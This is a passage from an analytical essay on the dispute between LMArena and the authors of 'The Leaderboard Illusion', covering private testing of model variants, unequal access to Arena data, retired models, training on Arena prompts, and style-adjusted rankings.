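In March 2025 the auditors tried selective submission themselves. They entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. They used only two because each extra test takes up volunteers' time. One copy scored 1052, with a margin of error of 21 to 22 points, and the other scored 1069, with a margin of 19 to 23. Four other models scored in between.

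LMArena replied that the margins overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is true, because with margins of that size two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and 17 is unremarkable. But the reply does not address the auditors' point that a company can benefit from ordinary noise by publishing 1069 and withholding 1052. LMArena has a stronger argument when it says there is no evidence the rankings would differ. Its ranking rule allows for margins of error, so a gap of 17 points need not change a model's official rank. That is little help to readers when a company advertises the score itself, as Meta did.

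LMArena also objected, rightly, that the auditors had left out the margins of error it had supplied. The May version includes them.

The other test used two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been strong candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1059, with a margin of 18 to 23 points, and the other scored 1097, with a margin of 25 to 29. Nine other models scored between them. These margins also overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference. If they are the usual 95% margins, a gap of 38 points would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

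This is some evidence that a company's final candidates can differ by enough to matter. But the paper describes the scores as the "extreme ends" of what the two models obtained. If the auditors chose the widest gap they saw, their own result suffers from selection bias. In any case, one pair of variants is too few to tell how much candidates usually differ, which the 50-point estimate depends on.

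### Whether companies knew the rules

"The Leaderboard Illusion" accused Chatbot Arena of an "unstated policy" that let favoured companies test many variants. LMArena replied by pointing to its published policy of March 2024.

LMSYS's published policy (2024) supports much of LMArena's reply. It let companies enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw them during testing. LMSYS would send the company the model's rating privately and then remove the model from the site. Anyone could therefore have known that some scores stayed private. "The Leaderboard Illusion" is also a little misleading when it refers to "retracting" scores, since a private variant never had a public score to retract.

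But the policy described each step of the test for "the model", in the singular. It did not state whether a company could test ten or 27 versions at once and publish only the best. "The Leaderboard Illusion" was right on this point. LMArena partly conceded it by promising to "explicitly state" the permission in future. In mid-2025 it revised the policy to say that all providers may test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints.

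Willison knew that companies previewed models on Chatbot Arena, but wrote that the scale of the practice surprised him. LMArena reported more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models in *Celebrating Community Impact*.

LMArena also denied favouritism. It said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more models. Cohere's nine tests suggest that a smaller company could get access, and the auditors do not report that LMArena turned anyone away. But companies had to know about private testing to use it, and Cohere found out only because it had complained about something else. Timing also explains why Meta had 27 variants and OpenAI three better than size does, as the auditors acknowledge, because their data ended just before the Llama 4 launch. There is fairly good evidence that some companies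 knew less than others about private testing, but little evidence that LMArena deliberately favoured anyone.

### Proposed and adopted rules

"The Leaderboard Illusion" asked LMArena to permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones. It also proposed a strict public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time per company. It argued that the limit would have to cover the whole company because LMArena cannot check the type or size of a model that runs on the company's own servers.

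LMArena promised milder changes. It would state that everyone could test multiple variants, and it would mark a model's score as "provisional" if the model's company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The mark would stay until the model had collected 2,000 votes after its release.

The threshold of 10 made little statistical sense because most of the error would have gone unmarked. With 2,000 votes each, the highest score among 10 identical copies of a model is already about 12 points too high, compared with 16 points among 27 copies. A limit of three would have cut the error to about 7 points. Publishing every score would not have removed the error either, but readers could have seen how many tries a company had and how much the results varied.

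The rule LMArena introduced in September 2025 was better than the one it had promised in one respect. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a score is now "preliminary" whenever a company has tested the model anonymously before release, however many variants it tried. But the label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", not the 2,000 originally promised.

*Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a 2026 version of Arena's policy, still lets companies test multiple variants, with no limit per company, and Arena still shares the results privately. The policy does limit private testing across the site. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Once a test of a public model has begun, the company cannot stop it and Arena will publish the score.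 This is the auditors' rule against retraction, applied only to models that are already public.

Arena could remove the luck by calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after its release. It has the means to do so, since in July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, although the changelog gives no reason. The "preliminary" mark is a weaker remedy, because it only warns readers that a score may be too high, and a company can leave the mark out of its launch post.

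LMArena has become a company. In its 2024 policy, it said its only funding was gifts of money and computing credits with "no strings attached". When it revised the policy in mid-2025, it dropped the question about funding and conflicts of interest. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports that the company now sells evaluation services that draw on the same votes as the leaderboard, and that there were 82 million votes by June 2026.

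There is no sign that this change loosened the rules on private testing. Meta tested its 27 variants under the older policy, and the written rules have since become clearer and somewhat stricter. But Arena still does not limit the number of private tests per company or publish every score, and AI companies that might buy its evaluations have good reason to oppose both measures.

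## Unequal access to Arena data, and whether it lets companies train for the ranking

Private testing also gives a company data. Chatbot Arena sends each prompt to both models in a battle, so a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the prompts sent to that model. It does not receive the votes with them, but it learns what visitors ask and can train its next model on those questions.

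Votes are harder to get. Under the policy of the time, a company could request 20% of the battles involving its own models. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere received 43,729 battles covering a year through such requests. In about half that time, Cohere's servers logged 567,319 requests from the site. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have no such log, so they depend on the 20% and whatever LMArena publishes.

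Each extra variant appears in additional battles, which gives the company more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Meta had far more variants. On 12 March 2025, three of its private variants appeared 59 times in the 152 battles the auditors sampled, so Meta may have received prompts from up to 39% of that day's battles through those three alone.

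### Who gets the battles

The auditors estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its public models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%. Proprietary models together had 61.4%, the 83 open-weight models had 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. By the auditors' method, the site's 3 million votes correspond to 6 million requests to models, so OpenAI's share would be about 1.2 million prompts.

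Part of this gap exists because there are more proprietary models. If the other 119 models in the audit were all proprietary, each had about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for an open-source one. The difference per model is therefore smaller than the totals suggest. But the estimates leave out private battles and count prompts that went to another company's servers toward a developer's share. Both choices probably make access look more equal than it was.

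LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not the 8.8% it attributed to the audit. It said the audit had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Most of the dispute is about which models count as "open". The revised audit classes models under licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT as open source, and Llama and Gemma as open-weight because their makers wrote their own licences. Together, the two groups account for 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure. Neither total shows how much data small developers get, because both include models from large companies, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

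"The Leaderboard Illusion" also measured how often the site showed each model. The highest daily rate for any one model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small AI company. OpenAI's peak came from GPT-4.5, which appeared in 34 of 100 sampled battles on 28 February 2025, when it was brand new. Google's came from a private variant called "enigma", which appeared in 52 of 152 battles, and Reka's figure rests on five battles. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances to record a high peak, though luck cannot explain a tenfold gap. The paper warns about the same selection bias in Arena scores.

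LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the service for visitors. Its April 2026 policy similarly allows "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models". This is a reasonable way to run a free website, and it explains much of the pattern without favouritism towards particular companies. But it also means the companies already in the lead collect the most prompts.

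The auditors would prefer a rule that LMArena's own researchers had proposed, which favours the pairs of models whose results are least certain. If a pair has n votes and its results have variance v, its chance of selection is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

which is the amount by which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. With equal variance, a pair with 100 votes would come up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. New models would still get plenty of battles under this rule, but popular ones would lose their advantage once their scores had settled.

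### Models that stopped appearing

When Chatbot Arena stops showing a model, the developer receives no more prompts through it, and the model's score no longer reflects what visitors are asking. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

Singh and colleagues call all 205 models "silently deprecated", which overstates the problem. By their breakdown, LMArena had officially retired 30% of the proprietary models and 2.4% of the open-weight ones, or about 38 models. Their percentages add up only if the 205 include those 38, which leaves about 167 that dropped out without notice, still more than two-thirds of all the public models. About 20% of proprietary models remained active, compared with about 12% of the others. This comparison does not adjust for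 the models' age or strength, so it can't show that LMArena treated open models more harshly than similar proprietary ones.

Retiring models can also change the scores of those that remain. The auditors showed this with a simulation of four imaginary models and two kinds of prompt. The table gives the first model's share of wins in each pairing, counting a tie as half a win.

| Pairing | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt |
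|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

Model D is poor at the first kind of prompt but easily beats B and C on the second. Suppose that every pair meets equally often, and that visitors switch from the first kind to the second halfway through. If all four models stay, they finish in the order A, B, D, C. If the site retires D at the halfway point, B keeps its 90% record against D and never meets it on the prompts where D would usually win. Retiring D therefore moves B ahead of A, and the order becomes B, A, C, D. In the auditors' fuller version, where the prompts change gradually, the models move in the same directions.

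This proves that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on the real site. Visitors' prompts did change. In the auditors' data, the non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of their battles against a rival to winning 80%. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger of two unchanged models kept about the same share of decisive votes through 2024, which also suggests that the real effect is milder.

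A second simulation, with seven models, ranked the bottom four in the wrong order when too few battles linked the models. The auditors did not show that Arena's real battle data had become that sparse.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its mid-2025 policy introduced a public list of them from 15 June. According to its changelog, that July it improved the weighting that corrects for unequal numbers of votes, including the lack of new votes for retired models. Battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the models that remain. This keeps the old and new models connected, but it also preserves the outdated results that cause the problem in the four-model example.

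Arena claims in its current policy that this weighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. That cannot be right for a retired model if prompts have changed since its retirement, because it has no battles on the newer prompts to weight. Arena has not adopted the auditors' proposal to retire the weakest 30% of models within each licence group.

### Training on Arena data

Past Arena prompts are useful for training partly because some of them recur. "The Leaderboard Illusion" examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of December's prompts, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. Most prompts were therefore new, but a company with a large collection would have seen some of the coming questions and would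 have a good idea of the rest. LMArena tightened its filter against repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter now removes about 10% of votes.

To measure how much such data could help, the auditors trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They trained each version for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step.

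The auditors then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one. The auditors also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
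| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit's much-quoted "112%" gain is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. Most of it came from the first 30% of Arena data.

The share of wins on ArenaHard against one opponent doubled. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter misread this figure in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, writing that access to the data "can double Arena scores". By the formula for Arena scores, the doubling would add about 200 points if human voters had made the same choices as GPT-4o, but the auditors did not test the three versions with human voters.

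LMArena objected that the experiment does not support a claim about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. "The Leaderboard Illusion" used ArenaHard because its results have a reported 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. The paper argues that its estimate is conservative, since large companies have far more Arena data than the experiment used.

LMArena is right to question the size of the gain, because a high correlation between two tests across ordinary models does not guarantee that training aimed at one will raise scores on the other by the same amount. GPT-4o may also score some habits higher than people would. Still, the prompts in ArenaHard came from Arena visitors, so training on such prompts very likely improves a model's chances with those visitors at least a little. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can help a company tune for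 the ranking, but only weak evidence of how many points the company would gain.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also concludes that such gains reflect overfitting and not better models, which goes too far. The MMLU results show that Arena data did not improve performance on academic questions, but a model can become more helpful in conversation without learning more facts. Having people judge the models' answers to ordinary chat prompts from another source would have been a better check. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers paired with them in training. This matters because a company that collects prompts through its servers still has to produce good answers to train on.

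None of this shows what any company did with its Arena data. The auditors think companies probably use the data, because a high rank is valuable, but they have no direct evidence. The closest thing to it is Zuckerberg's admission that Meta had tuned a version of Maverick for the leaderboard, but he did not say what data Meta had used. Using the prompts would not have broken LMArena's rules either. Arena says openly that it shares conversations from private tests with companies "to help them improve their models".

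Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, calls this "training on the test task", which he distinguishes from training on the test set. Learning from people's preferences is a legitimate way to build a model that people like, but it is unfair that some companies have much more preference data than others. LMArena did not accept that this was unfair. It wrote on X that every company "makes different choices about how to use and value human preferences", according to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*.

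Dominguez-Olmedo proposed that LMArena release all its data, arguing that a limit on future collection would let companies that already had large collections keep their advantage. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard and the names of the models, but only some of the prompts and answers. Outsiders can use the votes and names to check the ranking, but they can't train a chatbot on them without the text.

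### Adjusting the scores for style

If companies can learn what voters like, it matters whether voters are rewarding better answers or only better-looking ones. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) introduced LMArena's style control, which adds the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists between two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. It estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, then scores each language model as if its answers had matched its opponents' in style. Length had the largest effect. But longer answers may also be more complete, so the adjustment can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding.

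Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted the ranking for emojis and tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick dropped after the adjustment. This fits the suspicion that cheerfulness helped it stay as high as fifth under ordinary style control, although cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

The strongest later evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. Adjusting for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure together moved 36 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43.

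They then checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed better with tests that don't involve voting. They mainly compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using the 38 models that appeared in both. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the unadjusted ranking scored 0.717, the ranking adjusted for formatting alone scored 0.703, and the fully adjusted ranking scored 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered agreement with all six other benchmarks they tested, though every difference was small enough to be due to chance.

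So votes are quite informative about capability, and removing the effect of style does not make them more so, at least by this measure. This may be because stronger models also tend to organise their answers better. The check is incomplete because the index did not include GPT-5.3 and some other models that moved a long way. But Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking agrees fairly closely with Chatbot Arena's, at 0.792 for 49 shared models, so the result is probably relevant to both sites.

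*RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller study of ten models, found the same pattern. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but style control barely changed the correlation between the human ratings and the models' progress on benchmarks, which was 0.73 before and 0.72 after.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. They say that to find out how much of the style effect is bias, researchers would need to change an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed, and see whether the votes change.
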